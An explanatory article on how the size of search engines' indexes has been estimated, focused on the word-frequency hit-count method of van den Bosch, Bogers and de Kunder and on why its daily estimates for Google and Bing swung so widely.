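# Estimating the size of the indexed web from word frequencies: the method of van den Bosch, Bogers and de Kunder

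## What the indexed web is and how its size was first estimated

The indexed web is the set of all pages that at least one search engine holds in its index, the stored record from which it returns results. No search company publishes a list of these pages, so outsiders have to estimate their number. The website worldwidewebsize.com made such estimates almost daily from 2006 until January 2025. Its method compares how often a few dozen words occur in a known set of web pages with the number of results a search engine reports for the same words. *Estimating search engine index size variability* (2016), by van den Bosch, Bogers and de Kunder, describes the method and its first nine years of estimates. Their field is webometrics, the quantitative study of the web, but the work later drew readers from AI forecasting because the research group Epoch AI needed to know how much public human-written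 text exists for training language models.

### What an index leaves out

A search engine fills its index with a crawler, a program that follows links from page to page and copies what it finds. The crawler can't copy everything, because many servers generate a page for any address a visitor types, which makes the number of possible pages unlimited. *Index size and estimation*, a textbook section from Stanford NLP, gives the example of a yahoo.com address with a nonsense ending, which returned a valid page with a notice that no such page existed. Some spammers generate endless pages in this way to keep a crawler inside their site. The fraction of the web that an engine covers is therefore undefined until someone decides which pages to count.

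Plenty of ordinary pages stay out of the index too. Dahn (2000), in *Counting Angels on a Pinhead*, listed the main kinds at the time: pages reachable only through a search form (company filings, patents), pages behind a free registration, pages that site owners had marked off limits to crawlers, and most PDF files. Anyone with a browser could read these, but the engines mostly did not have them. Engines also leave pages out by choice. A director at Excite, then a major engine, said the company ignored a large part of the web because it thought its users would not want those pages.

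In *A technique for measuring the relative size and overlap of public Web search engines* (1998), Bharat and Broder, two researchers at Digital Equipment Corporation, rejected the option of asking search companies for their lists of indexed addresses. The lists are trade secrets, and even if a company handed one over, an outsider could not be sure that the engine had fetched every page on it. Even an insider would have to decide what to count. According to Stanford NLP, engines often index only the first few thousand words of a page, can return pages they know only from other pages' links, and keep some pages in tiers that a normal search never reaches.

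### Hit counts and document frequencies

An outsider can see the hit count, the number that a search engine reports above its results, as in "about 1,200,000 results". When the full collection is available, the corresponding quantity is the document frequency, which is the number of documents that contain a given word at least once. For example, if "basketball" appears seven times on one page of a ten-page collection, once on another and nowhere else, the word occurs eight times but its document frequency is two.

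Anyone who has the ten pages can check the count of two, but nobody outside the company can check the count of 1,200,000. The search engine usually hasn't counted all the matching pages either. It extrapolates from the part of its index that it searched before it had enough results to show. Bharat and Broder distrusted reported counts in 1998 because they might include duplicates, several addresses for one page, or pages that no longer existed, and their method doesn't use hit counts.

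### The overlap method

The idea comes from wildlife counts, where it is called capture-recapture. Researchers catch some animals, mark and release them, then catch some more and see how many are marked. Mauldin, in *Measuring the Web with Lycos*, applied it to a single search engine in February 1995. Lycos had a list of 1,647,617 addresses. A week of fresh crawling found 182,672, of which 101,260, or about 55%, were already on the list. If the fresh batch were a random sample of the web, the old list would hold about 55% of the web, and the web would have just under 3 million pages. (Mauldin printed 2.825 million, which does not quite follow from the other figures.) Mauldin called the result a lower bound, because Lycos fetched popular documents first and so kept finding pages it already had.

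Bharat and Broder used two engines at a time, call them A and B:

1. Send engine A a random query and pick one page at random from the results.
2. Fetch that page, take its eight or so rarest words, and send them to engine B as a query that should match hardly anything else. If the page's address comes back, B has it.
3. Repeat this thousands of times to get the share of A's pages that B also holds.
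4. Do the whole thing in the other direction, starting from B.

The pages that both engines hold are the same pages whichever side one starts from. The size of A times the share of A found in B must therefore equal the size of B times the share of B found in A. Rearranged:

size of A / size of B = (share of B's pages found in A) / (share of A's pages found in B)

In an invented example, engine A holds 1,000 pages, engine B holds 400, and 200 are in both, but the person measuring doesn't know these figures. Of 50 pages drawn from A, about 10 (20%) are also in B. Of 50 drawn from B, about 25 (50%) are also in A. Dividing 50 by 20 gives 2.5, the true ratio of A's size to B's. In the real measurements of November 1997, HotBot held 39% of the pages sampled from AltaVista, and AltaVista held 50% of those sampled from HotBot, which made AltaVista about 1.28 times as large.

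This is only a ratio, so the measurer needs the size of one engine to get a number of pages. If A's owner announces that A has 1,000 pages, then B has 400, and together they cover 1,200 different pages. To include the pages that neither engine has, the measurer must assume that B's pages are a random draw from the whole web. A then holds the same share of the web as it does of B, which is 50%, so the web has 2,000 pages.

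Bharat and Broder applied the same steps to real figures, starting from the 100 million pages that AltaVista had announced in a press release. They estimated that AltaVista held 62% of the pages in the four engines they compared, which put the combined total at about 160 million. Only 1.4% of those pages were in all four engines. They also estimated that AltaVista held about half of each rival's pages, which put the static public web at about 200 million pages.

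Bharat and Broder were reassured about the assumption of a random draw because AltaVista held a steady share of its three rivals' pages (51%, 50% and 50%). This support is limited, because the shares would have been just as steady if all four engines had drawn at random from the same well-linked half of the web, and the web would then have been twice as big as estimated. Bharat and Broder acknowledged that engines favour well-connected pages with a lot of text, so they thought the true figure was probably above 200 million.

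### What ranking does to the sample

Step 1 is the weak point, because a search engine doesn't return every page that matches a query, and Bharat and Broder could pick only from the first 100 results. A page that always ranks below the top 100 never gets into the sample.

Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 pages in the invented engine A are popular and always rank at the top, that B has 160 popular pages, and that the two engines share 150 of these popular pages. The other 50 shared pages are obscure. Someone who samples only from the top results will estimate that 75% of A's pages are in B, when the true share is 20%, and that 94% of B's pages are in A, when the true share is 50%. The estimated size ratio of A to B will be 1.25 instead of 2.5, and the estimated size of the web will be about 1,070 pages instead of 2,000.

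Real rankings are less extreme, but they bias the result in the same direction, because the pages one engine ranks highly are the ones its rivals are most likely to have too. Bharat and Broder had inside access to AltaVista's index, so they could check this by drawing pages from it without going through the ranking. They expected the overlap to fall, and preliminary experiments confirmed that it did. Outsiders can avoid the ranking by using narrow queries that return fewer than 100 results, but this replaces the ranking bias with a bias towards long pages with a wide vocabulary, which match such queries more often than short pages do.

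### The estimates from 1997 to 2005

Steve Lawrence and Lee Giles of the NEC Research Institute got a higher estimate for almost the same date. In December 1997 they sent real queries from their colleagues to six search engines and used the overlap between the results to estimate the size of the indexed web at 320 million pages. They published this figure in 1998, and in 1999 they published a new estimate of 800 million pages for February of that year.

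These two numbers don't show how fast the web was growing, because Lawrence and Giles changed their method between the studies, as Chalmers pointed out in a news report on the second. They reached the 800 million by picking internet addresses at random and testing each for a web server, not by measuring overlap. Dahn derived a growth rate of 4.25% a month from the two numbers (compounded properly, they imply nearer 7%). Adrian Dobra and Stephen Fienberg then reworked the earlier estimate with statistical methods for estimating populations. According to van den Bosch and colleagues, they concluded that the web had contained about 788 million pages in 1998, more than twice what Lawrence and Giles had said. The web was surely growing in those years, but with this revised estimate, most of the apparent growth between the two studies disappears.

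Gulli and Signorini made the last big estimate of this kind in *The Indexable Web is More than 11.5 Billion Pages* (2005). They kept Bharat and Broder's design but used 438,141 one-word queries instead of a few tens of thousands of longer ones. They took the words from DMOZ, a human-edited web directory with pages in more than 75 languages. By then the engines let anyone look up an address directly, so step 2 no longer needed the rare words. In January 2005 Google held about 68% of the pages sampled from its rivals. The four largest engines together held about 9.4 billion pages, nearly 29% of which were in all four. The indexable web, meaning everything those engines would consider indexing, came to at least 11.5 billion pages.

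This estimate also depends on the index sizes that the companies declared, since at least one is needed to turn the ratios into page counts. ClickZ's *New Study Sizes Up the Web* compared the declared sizes with the new estimates. Google's matched almost exactly (8.1 billion declared, 8.0 billion estimated), but Ask declared 2.5 billion and was estimated at 5.3 billion. Gulli was also director of advanced products at Ask's parent company. Either Ask understated the size of its index or the ratios were well off for at least one engine, and a single round of measurements can't show which.

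Each of these figures was measured on a single date, and nobody repeated the same measurement often enough to see whether it would produce a similar result a month later. The engines were also changing quickly. Northern Light, the largest engine in Lawrence and Giles's second study, had 128 million pages when they measured it in February 1999 and more than 150 million by the time they published in July. Because the few estimates used different methods and different sets of engines, a change in the total could mean that the web had grown, that an engine had changed its index, or that the researchers had changed their procedure.

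### A thesis in Tilburg

Maurice de Kunder estimated the size of the indexed web by running one fixed procedure every day. The procedure began as a master's thesis at Tilburg University in the Netherlands, *Geschatte Grootte van het Geïndexeerde World Wide Web* ("Estimated size of the indexed World Wide Web"). The thesis was 68 pages long and in Dutch, according to the Daily Herald's *If you could print out the whole Internet*. The newspaper dates it to 2007, but the 2016 article lists it under 2006, which fits better because the daily measurements started on 13 March 2006.

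De Kunder used the hit counts that Bharat and Broder had avoided to estimate the size of each engine's index separately, scaling up from document frequencies in a collection of DMOZ pages. He still had to estimate the overlap between engines, because adding Google's index to a rival's counts the shared pages twice. With 784 test words, he found in 2006 that only 9.61% of Google's pages were missing from Microsoft's engine. Gulli and Signorini had put the missing share at about 44% a year earlier. Part of the difference may be real, because Microsoft had been developing its engine in the meantime, but de Kunder took the pages from the results the engines returned, where ranking inflates the overlap. The website that grew out of the thesis uses even fewer results, only the top ten. De Kunder (2025), in *The size of the World Wide Web (The Internet)*, says that the overlap is therefore too high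 and the combined total too low, which is why the headline on the site reads "at least".

Antal van den Bosch and Toine Bogers joined de Kunder to write up the results for other researchers. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Search Engine Index Size* was the first version, a paper for a 2015 conference on scientometrics. A longer article followed in the journal *Scientometrics* in February 2016. Both cover the same daily estimates for Google and for Microsoft's engine, by then called Bing, from March 2006 to January 2015.

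## From word frequencies to a number of pages

If half the pages in a known collection contain the word "are", and a search engine reports 1 million pages that contain it, the engine should hold about 2 million pages. Van den Bosch and colleagues introduce their method with this example. The method does the same calculation for 28 words and takes the average. For a single word the formula is:

estimated size = hit count × pages in the reference corpus / document frequency in the reference corpus

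The reference corpus is the known collection, where the researchers can count everything. The formula works if the word occurs in the same share of pages in the engine's index as in the reference corpus. If the engine's share is 20% higher, the estimate will be 20% too high, even if the hit count is exact.

### The reference corpus and the pivot words

In the spring of 2006, van den Bosch and colleagues drew 761,817 addresses at random from DMOZ and crawled them. They threw out dead links, pages that used frames (several files shown in one window) and pages that redirected the visitor too often. This left 531,624 pages with 254 million words, an average of 478 words a page.

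Van den Bosch, Bogers and de Kunder call the words they send to the search engine pivot words. To choose them, they ranked the words in the corpus by frequency, took the most frequent one, and moved down the ranking by multiplying the rank by 1.6 each time, which puts the 28th word somewhere near rank 325,000. The most frequent pivot words include "and", "of" and "to". Further down are "basketball" and "preliminary", and near the bottom are "illini" (the nickname of the University of Illinois sports teams), the French "chèque" and the Catalan "rectificació". A random draw from the vocabulary would have been useless because nearly all of the 4.4 million different words in the corpus are rare. In a typical collection, about half the words occur only once, and many of those don't occur in another collection at all.

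The printed list has only 27 words. The missing one is almost certainly "the", because the series starts with the most frequent word and the article elsewhere treats "the" as a pivot word.

For three of the words the article gives the document frequency, which is enough to work out how many pages each reported hit stands for:

| Pivot word | DMOZ pages that contain it | Estimated pages per reported hit |
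|---|---|---|
| the | 359,419 | 1.5 |
| basketball | 5,183 | 103 |
| illini | 86 | 6,182 |

An imaginary engine with 30 billion pages and the same mix of words as DMOZ should report about 20.3 billion hits for "the", 292 million for "basketball" and 4.9 million for "illini". Each count would give an estimate of 30 billion pages. If the engine reported a million hits too many for every word, the estimate from "the" would rise by a negligible 1.5 million pages, but the estimate from "illini" would rise by 6.2 billion.

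A proportional error, by contrast, has the same effect for every word, so 10% too many hits makes the estimate 10% too high. Engines usually round their hit counts to three or four significant digits, which shifts an estimate by half a percent at most. Rare words still give less reliable estimates, because chance has a larger relative effect on a small count. Another random draw of DMOZ pages could easily have contained 95 pages with "illini" instead of 86, and every estimate from that word would then have been about a tenth lower. For "the", the same kind of chance variation changes the estimate by about 0.1%.

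### Four collections of known size

Van den Bosch and colleagues tested the method on four collections whose documents they could count: New York Times articles, Reuters newswire stories, the English Wikipedia, and a batch of DMOZ pages that they had kept out of the reference corpus. The standard deviation measures the spread of the single-word estimates. Dividing it by the square root of 28 gives the standard error, a rough measure of how much the average would change with a different set of words. The last column, which is not in the article, gives each error as a number of standard errors.

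| Collection | Average words per document | True number of documents | Estimate | Standard deviation | Error | Error in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 837 | 1,234,426 | 2,789,696 | 1,821,823 | +126% | +4.5 |
| Reuters | 295 | 453,844 | 422,271 | 409,648 | −7.0% | −0.4 |
| Wikipedia | 447 | 2,112,923 | 2,189,790 | 1,385,105 | +3.6% | +0.3 |
| Held-out DMOZ pages | 477 | 19,966 | 19,699 | 5,839 | −1.3% | −0.2 |

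The result for the held-out DMOZ pages is the least informative, because they come from the same source as the reference corpus. It confirms that the procedure works when its main assumption is true. The small error for Wikipedia, 3.6%, is partly luck, because one standard error there is about 12% of the true size and a larger error would be expected. In the 2015 conference version, van den Bosch and colleagues gave the Wikipedia estimate as 2,024,792, which is 4.2% too low, with the same standard deviation.

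The New York Times estimate is too high by 1.56 million documents, or about 4.5 standard errors, which is too much for an unlucky choice of words to plausibly explain. The standard error is probably overstated, since it treats the 28 words as a random draw, and an average over evenly spaced words should vary less. Using 2,800 words would cut the standard error to a tenth, but the average would still be more than twice the true number.

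### Long documents and English documents

Document length causes part of the error. The average New York Times article has 837 words, 1.75 times as many as the average DMOZ page. A rare word is therefore about 1.75 times as likely to appear in an article as in a DMOZ page, and the estimate from that word is about 75% too high. Longer documents can't inflate the estimate from a common word as much. "The" already occurs in 68% of DMOZ pages, so even if every document in a collection contained it, the estimate would be only 48% too high.

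Both versions of the paper state the assumption that documents in the two collections are about the same length. But in their list of possible biases, van den Bosch and colleagues write that their method avoids the bias towards long pages that Bharat and Broder described, because it never uses the result pages. The method does avoid this bias in sampling results, but page length still affects the hit counts, as the newspaper test demonstrates.

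But length explains an overestimate of at most about 75%, and the actual one was 126%. The Reuters stories, at 295 words, are so short that a rare word should give an estimate nearly 40% too low, yet the average estimate was only 7% too low. The estimates for both news collections were well above what length predicts.

A likely reason is that DMOZ contains pages in many languages, while both news collections are in English, so common English words occur in a larger share of the news documents. The single-word estimates for Wikipedia fit this explanation. The most common words gave estimates that were too high, especially "was", as one would expect of an encyclopedia that mostly describes the past. The German "vielfalt" and the French "chèque" gave estimates that were too low, and "very", "basketball" and "definite" were about right. The overestimates and underestimates happened to cancel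 out.

The method leaves a word with no hits out of the average instead of counting it as zero, which may have made the newspaper estimate worse. A newspaper archive may well contain no "rectificació" or "accordée". If four of the 28 words were missing, leaving them out would raise the average by a sixth.

In 2015 van den Bosch and colleagues suggested that the estimates for Reuters and Wikipedia were too low because their documents were short. A year later the Wikipedia estimate was too high, which left only the Reuters estimate to support this explanation. Document length still affects the estimates for search engines. If the average page in Google's index became twice as long as the DMOZ pages of 2006, the estimates from rare words would roughly double even if no pages were added.

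### The average and the median

Van den Bosch and colleagues fitted a line to the Wikipedia estimates. It rises by about 470,000 pages, more than a fifth of Wikipedia's true size, for every tenfold increase in a word's frequency in DMOZ. The final figure therefore depends on the mix of common and rare words. Their early experiments with other sets of 28 words gave closely matching averages, but they spaced all the sets the same way, so each set would have contained the same trend. The agreement shows that the method is stable, but not that it is accurate.

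The plain average is also sensitive to an error in a single word's hit count. If 27 words give the correct size and the hit count for the 28th is ten times too high, the average rises by 32%. The median, the middle value when the estimates are in order, doesn't change. On Wikipedia, the median would probably have done at least as well as the average, because the words that gave accurate estimates were those of medium frequency.

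It is unclear whether the median would have corrected the New York Times estimate. A median is never more than one standard deviation from the average, so here it could be anywhere from about 1.0 to 4.6 million documents. The true number was 1.2 million. Van den Bosch and colleagues defend the average by saying that it is reasonably accurate for collections of web pages. They tested two such collections, one of which was DMOZ.

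### How DMOZ differs from a search engine's index

The hand-picked pages in DMOZ are probably better than the average web page, and van den Bosch and colleagues suspect that they also have richer text. Richer text would lower the estimates, because the reference pages would contain more of the pivot words and the formula divides by the document frequency of those words. Van den Bosch and colleagues suggest instead that it might make the estimates too high. The estimate was too high in the New York Times test, but there the collection being estimated had the richer documents. A comparison of DMOZ with a nearly random sample of the web would show how large the effect is, but they had not made one.

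They also cite older research by Dennis Fetterly and colleagues, who found that about a third of web pages were duplicates and about 8% were spam. They acknowledge this bias but don't correct for it. Duplicates need not distort the estimate, since a copy of an ordinary page contains ordinary words and counts as one more page, but they do matter when measuring how much different text the web contains. Spam can raise or lower the estimate, because some spam pages are full of popular words and others have hardly any text.

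The dominance of English in DMOZ is more serious. Suppose that 80% of the reference pages are in English but only 50% of the engine's pages are. An estimate from "the" will then be 50/80 of the true size, or about 38% too low. Van den Bosch and colleagues accept that they may be undercounting pages in languages such as Mandarin and Spanish. They propose estimating each language separately from the DMOZ pages in that language, and mention a result of nearly 2 billion pages for Dutch. On 15 January 2025, the website *The size of the World Wide Web (The Internet)* listed at least 2.04 billion pages for the Dutch web and at least 3.98 billion for the whole indexed web. More than half of all pages would then be Dutch, so at least one of these figures must be badly wrong.

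The reference corpus contains every page in full. If an engine has indexed only the top of a long page, the words further down produce no hits and the estimate comes out too low. Van den Bosch and colleagues say they can't shorten the reference pages to match, because outsiders have no practical way to find out where an engine stops indexing a page.

The corpus is also old, but van den Bosch, Bogers and de Kunder argue that the frequencies of the pivot words are unlikely to change dramatically in something as big as the web. This is surely right for "the" in English text, but less certain for "nfl" or "headlines". The argument also doesn't cover page length or the mix of languages, which can both change while English stays the same.

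### The website's version

De Kunder's description of the method on the website gives 50 words and more than 1 million DMOZ pages, while the article has 28 words and about half as many pages. But his figure for the share of reference pages containing "the", 67.61%, is exactly the share in the article's smaller corpus.

His worked example using that percentage contains a mistake. He writes that if Google reports 14.1 billion pages with "the", its index has 23.63301 billion pages, but dividing 14.1 billion by 0.6761 gives about 20.9 billion. The printed figure is 14.1 billion times 1.6761, which adds 67.61% to the hit count instead of dividing the count by 0.6761. The daily estimates can't contain the same mistake, because for a rare word it would give an index size barely larger than the hit count.

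Van den Bosch, Bogers and de Kunder treat Google and Bing separately in the article, because they thought de Kunder's overlap figures from 2006 were too old to use. On the website, de Kunder adds the two engines' estimated sizes and subtracts their overlap, which he measures daily with random words from DMOZ. The headline figure, "GB", starts with Google and adds the pages that only Bing has. A second figure, "BG", does the reverse.

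With accurate inputs, the order of the engines would make no difference. But suppose that the hit counts put Google at 40 billion pages and Bing at 10 billion, and that the 2006 overlap figures apply, with 9.61% of Google's pages missing from Microsoft's engine and 8.73% of Microsoft's missing from Google. Starting with Google gives 40 billion plus 8.73% of 10 billion, or 40.9 billion. Starting with Bing gives 10 billion plus 9.61% of 40 billion, or 13.8 billion. The totals differ because the inputs are inconsistent. By Bharat and Broder's ratio, the overlap figures imply two indexes of almost equal size, but the hit counts make Google's four times as large as Bing's. With inputs like these, the headline figure is only slightly larger than the estimate for Google alone.

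### Sampling an index directly

Other researchers have tried to do without hit counts or a reference corpus. Ziv Bar-Yossef and Maxim Gurevich, computer scientists at the Technion in Israel, start from a query pool, a long fixed list of queries. Their 2008 paper, *Random Sampling from a Search Engine's Index*, gives the example of an engine with 100 documents and a pool of two queries. One query returns 99 documents and the other returns two, with one document in both sets of results. Someone who picks a query at random and then a random result will land on one of the second query's two documents about half the time. To estimate the size of the index, the sampler has to correct for this bias.

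Bar-Yossef and Gurevich (2010), in *Efficient Search Engine Measurements*, do so with this formula:

estimated size = queries in the pool × results for the chosen query / number of pool queries that return the chosen document

In the example, a draw through the first query nearly always gives 2 × 99 / 1 = 198. A draw through the second gives 2 × 2 / 1 = 4. If the draw picks the shared document, the result is halved, to 99 or 2, so that the document isn't counted twice. Most single draws give results far from 100, but the average of the results, weighted by how often each occurs, is exactly 100.

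The last term is difficult to measure. A researcher can read a document and count how many of the pool's queries it matches, but the engine shows only the top results, so it may not return the document for all of them. The count is then too high and the estimate too low. An earlier method by Andrei Broder and colleagues had this weakness. Bar-Yossef and Gurevich instead send the engine some of the matching queries and check whether it returns the document.

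They tested both methods on their own search engine, which held 2.4 million English pages from DMOZ. The older method was wrong by up to 60%, and theirs by 0.01%. They had taken their queries from a fifth of the collection and measured the rest, so the conditions were favourable, as in the held-out DMOZ test. In July 2009 they tried two unnamed major commercial engines, with a pool of 2.37 billion queries that searched web addresses for numbers and words. Their estimates were 3.8 and 3.5 times as high as those from the older method. When they left on the engines' usual filters, which hide duplicates and group pages from one site, about half the pages disappeared.

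A page that matches none of the queries cannot be selected, so these estimates may still be too low. Pages whose addresses contained only non-English words were less likely to match, so direct sampling also has a language bias. It also takes many queries. Each method got a million in the tests on the researchers' own engine, while a commercial engine allowed one user a few thousand a day. The method of van den Bosch and colleagues needed 28 queries.

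Nobody seems to have run the two approaches side by side. Khelghati, Hiemstra and van Keulen, in *Size Estimation of Non-Cooperative Data Collections*, compared several estimators on real collections whose sizes were reliably known, and according to van den Bosch and colleagues a modified version of Bar-Yossef and Gurevich's method did best. The comparison did not include extrapolation from hit counts. Arunachalam, Koumpis and Handschuh (2018), in *Webometrics*, describe it in a review but don't test it. They say that every method suffers from sampling bias and that search companies disclose almost nothing.

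*Resource Selection for Federated Search on the Web* (Nguyen, Demeester and colleagues, 2016) comes closest to an outside test of the method. It applied the same formula to 108 search engines, with ClueWeb09, a large research crawl, as the reference corpus. Instead of hit counts, it used the number of results collected for each query, which was never more than ten. The formula gave estimates of 562 million pages for Google and 485 million for the film database IMDb, while an overlap method gave fewer than 1 million for Google. The limit of ten results distorts all these figures, so we can't use them to judge how accurate the hit-count version is.

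The trial shows that the estimate depends heavily on the reference corpus. An engine that covers a bit of everything, as ClueWeb09 does, gets a high estimate, while a huge specialised collection that matches only a few of the words gets a low one. Nguyen and colleagues also considered sample-resample, an older technique that relies on the document frequencies engines report. They judged it unsuitable in many cases because many engines don't report these numbers or report them inaccurately.

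## Why the estimates swing, and why they stopped

From 13 March 2006 to 20 January 2015, de Kunder's scripts sent Google and Bing the 28 pivot words every day and read the hit counts from the first results page. Van den Bosch and colleagues got usable data for Google on 3,027 of the 3,235 days and for Bing on 3,002. Nearly all the missing Google days fall into ten gaps that de Kunder lists on *The size of the World Wide Web (The Internet)*. The engines kept changing their web pages, and each time someone had to adapt the scripts.

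The estimates did not grow steadily, as van den Bosch and colleagues had thought they might. The estimate for Google's index peaked at 49.4 billion pages in mid-December 2011. Between 24 November 2014 and 5 January 2015, it rose from 1.96 billion to 45.7 billion, a 23-fold increase in six weeks. Most of the very low estimates were short-lived. The estimates for Bing were usually lower than those for Google and moved differently.

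Van den Bosch and colleagues suggest that the indexed web may have stopped growing, partly because some content has moved to places that search engines don't index. The estimates fluctuate too much to show this. Growth of half over the nine years would be hard to distinguish from no growth at all. A single estimate made on 24 November 2014 would have put Google's index at 2 billion pages.

### How an engine arrives at a hit count

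For every word, a search engine keeps a list of the pages that contain it, called a postings list. Pandu Nayak, Google's vice president of search, testified in October 2023, during the US government's antitrust case against Google, that Google goes down the list for each word in the query and picks out the pages that are on all of them (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Transcript of Bench Trial*, 2023). The lists are too long to read to the end, so Google puts the pages that are probably good near the top and stops when it has some tens of thousands. Nayak didn't mention hit counts in this explanation.

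But an engine that stops early has to extrapolate its hit count from the part of the list it has read, as van den Bosch and colleagues point out. Suppose an engine with 30 billion pages stops after 10,000 matches, and its pages have the same mix of words as DMOZ. It will stop after about 15,000 pages for "the" (one two-millionth of the index) and about 62 million pages for "illini" (0.2%). In both cases, the hit count will be too high if the word is more common in pages at the top of the list than further down.

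The index is too large for one computer, so the engine spreads it over many servers. The count can also be wrong if some of them are overloaded or haven't received the latest update.

The engine therefore needs some rule for turning a partial count into a total. If its engineers changed that rule, the estimated size of the index would change even if no pages were added or removed.

### Tests of hit counts

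Ronald Rousseau tracked the hit counts for "saxophone", "trumpet" and "pope" for 12 weeks in 1998. According to van den Bosch and colleagues, AltaVista's counts varied greatly, which Rousseau attributed to a new version of the engine. Ten years later, Mike Thelwall compared the counts for 1,587 single words in Google, Yahoo and Microsoft's engine. The counts were strongly correlated, so words that were common in one engine tended to be common in the others, but the engines reported very different numbers of pages for the same words.

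Van den Bosch and colleagues cite two later studies on the reliability of hit counts. Uyar (2009) found that hit counts were nearly twice as accurate for single words as for queries of several words, which favors their method because it uses only single words. However, Thelwall and Sud (2012) found that counts from Bing's API, a service that lets programs send queries directly, could vary by up to 50%, and they advised against using them in webometric research.

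A 50% error in one word's estimate would change the average over 28 words by only about 2%. Independent errors in individual words therefore can't explain the 23-fold rise in the average, and its cause must have affected most of the words at once.

Font-Julian, Ontalba Ruipérez and Orduña Malea (2018), in *Hit count estimate variability for website-specific queries in search engines*, measured how much the count changes within a single search. They searched Google and Bing for pages from each of 100 websites of Spanish rare-disease associations and recorded the count shown on the first and last pages of results. Google's median count was 313 on the first page and 145.5 on the last. Bing's medians were close, at 146 and 135, but its large counts could also drop sharply. For the Library of Congress website, Bing reported 2,300,000 results on the first page and 626 on the fiftieth.

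The smaller number isn't necessarily the right one. Google's counts for the two largest association websites fell from 79,800 to 567 and from 42,700 to 569. Two such different sites are unlikely to both have just under 570 pages, so Google probably stops listing results at about that point. Font-Julian and colleagues recommend the first page for studies that follow counts over time, and van den Bosch and colleagues used it. This makes the counts more comparable from day to day, but they may all still be wrong.

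The linguist Adam Kilgarriff objected to this way of working in a 2007 article, *Googleology is bad science*. As van den Bosch and colleagues summarise it, the behaviour of commercial search engines varies in ways that have no natural connection to the collection of pages they claim to index. They agree with Kilgarriff, and mention cases in which engines reported inflated or otherwise false counts. But they also conclude that their own series measures "the genuine extrinsic variability of the indices", meaning real changes in what Google and Bing held. These positions are hard to reconcile, because if hit counts can change for reasons unrelated to the collection, a jump in them doesn't show that the collection has changed.

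### Did the indexes really change?

Van den Bosch and colleagues give two main arguments that changes in the search engines caused the swings. The first is that estimates from different words move together. They plotted separate estimates from "the", "basketball" and "illini", which have very different frequencies, and all three followed the same broad course. This is good evidence that the choice of words doesn't cause the swings. The reference corpus can't be the cause either, because it never changed.

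The estimates from different words moved together, but this doesn't show that pages came and went, because a change in the way Google scales up its counts would have the same effect. The estimates also agreed less closely than they would have if only the number of pages had changed. From mid-2011 to the end of 2013, the estimate from "the" was about 20% below the average, while the one from "basketball" was 10 to 20 billion pages above it. The record estimate of 49.4 billion pages falls in this period, and "the" alone would have given about 40 billion. Either the mix of pages had changed or Google was estimating counts for common and less common words differently.

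The second argument is about timing. Van den Bosch and colleagues searched company blogs and the trade site Search Engine Watch for announced changes to the engines' indexing or ranking, and found 24 for Google and 12 for Bing. Twenty of the Google changes and six of the Bing changes seemed to coincide with a sudden jump or step in the estimates. One was Caffeine, the new index Google launched in June 2010.

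Van den Bosch, Bogers and de Kunder don't say how many matches to expect by chance, which depends on how much of the graph the jumps cover. If they cover half of it, about 12 of the 24 Google dates will match by chance on average, and the probability of 20 or more matches is below one in 1,000. If they cover three quarters, the average rises to 18, and the probability of 20 or more is about one in four. Matches are also easier to find because the graph shows 31-day averages, which turn a one-day jump into a month-long slope. For Bing, 6 matches out of 12 is the number expected by chance if jumps cover half the graph.

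Even if the Google matches are real, they show only that changes at Google affected the hit counts. Some of the matching changes were Panda updates, which altered how Google ranked pages. The engine estimates its totals from the top of the postings lists, and a new ranking can put different pages there, so the hit counts can change even when the index does not.

The estimates for both engines peaked in October 2014. Van den Bosch and colleagues think it highly unlikely that the indexable web grew from 20 to 30 billion pages within weeks, and they found no announcement from Bing explaining its jump. The two engines belonged to rival companies, but the same scripts measured both. De Kunder's list shows no counts from 10 July to 17 September 2014, the longest gap in the nine years, and the peak came shortly after the scripts started working again. The timing may be a coincidence, but a change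 in the scripts would at least explain why the estimates for both engines jumped.

A daily check on a few hundred known pages would have helped settle the question. If Google's index had really shrunk to 1.96 billion pages in November 2014, most of those pages should have disappeared from its results and come back by January. Van den Bosch and colleagues don't report such a check. Without one, the most likely explanation for the largest swings is that Google changed how it reported its counts, though some of the smaller steps may well be real.

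### The website's later readings

The website kept running after the study ended, and its headline figure looks surprisingly stable. It was at least 4.66 billion pages in mid-March 2016, according to Live Science's *How Big Is the Internet, Really?*, and 4.77 billion on 9 May 2023, according to Siteefy's *How many websites are there?* TechSpot gave 4.57 billion for October 2024 and cited it as a sign of significant growth, although it was lower than the 2016 figure. The last headline figure, for 15 January 2025, is 3.98 billion.

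These numbers don't continue the study's series for Google, because the headline figure combines two engines. The website's two totals, one starting with each engine, can also be far apart. *Web Archive Analytics* (Völske, Bevendorff and colleagues, 2021) cites the site for an estimate of about 60 billion pages in 2020, with a lower bound of 5.6 billion. *Future Web Growth and its Consequences for Web Search Architectures* (2013) gives 17 billion and 46 billion for June 2011, "depending on the estimation technique". Each pair is probably the website's two totals.

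De Kunder writes that the headline is the total that starts with Google, but this is hard to reconcile with the numbers. Such a total can't be smaller than the estimate for Google alone, so a headline of 4.66 billion in March 2016 would mean that Google's estimate had fallen by about 90% since January 2015. The 60 billion in 2020 would then have to come mostly from Bing, with an index about ten times as large as Google's. A simpler assumption is that the labels are swapped and the headline starts with Bing. Google's estimate would then have been near 60 billion in 2020, not far above its earlier peak.

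This would also explain why Dutch pages seemed to make up half of the indexed web. The site's figure for them is only about 3% of 60 billion.

### Nayak's "maybe"

The antitrust trial also produced a figure that did not come from the method. A government lawyer, Kenneth Dintzer, asked Nayak whether Google's index had held about 400 billion documents in 2020. Nayak answered, "I don't know the specific number, but maybe," according to the transcript of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. A document in this sense is a web page, according to notes in the U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025).

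The 400 billion figure came from the lawyer, and Nayak neither confirmed nor rejected it, though people often quote it as Google's own. The lawyer is unlikely to have made it up, and Nayak would probably have objected if it were wildly wrong. If it is roughly right, the site's higher figure for 2020 was too low by a factor of nearly seven, and its lower figure by a factor of about 70. Part of the gap could come from pages that Google stores but ordinary searches never reach, since these may not add to the hit counts. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* (2022) estimates 250 billion pages, which is also far above anything in the nine-year series.

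Nayak also said that the index had shrunk for a time, so van den Bosch and colleagues are right that real changes happen. Zyppy's *How Many Pages Is Google’s Search Index Size?* quotes Nayak's explanation that web pages had become larger and Google was storing more information about each one, so fewer fitted into the same space. These gradual pressures can't explain a 23-fold increase in six weeks.

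### Why the site stopped

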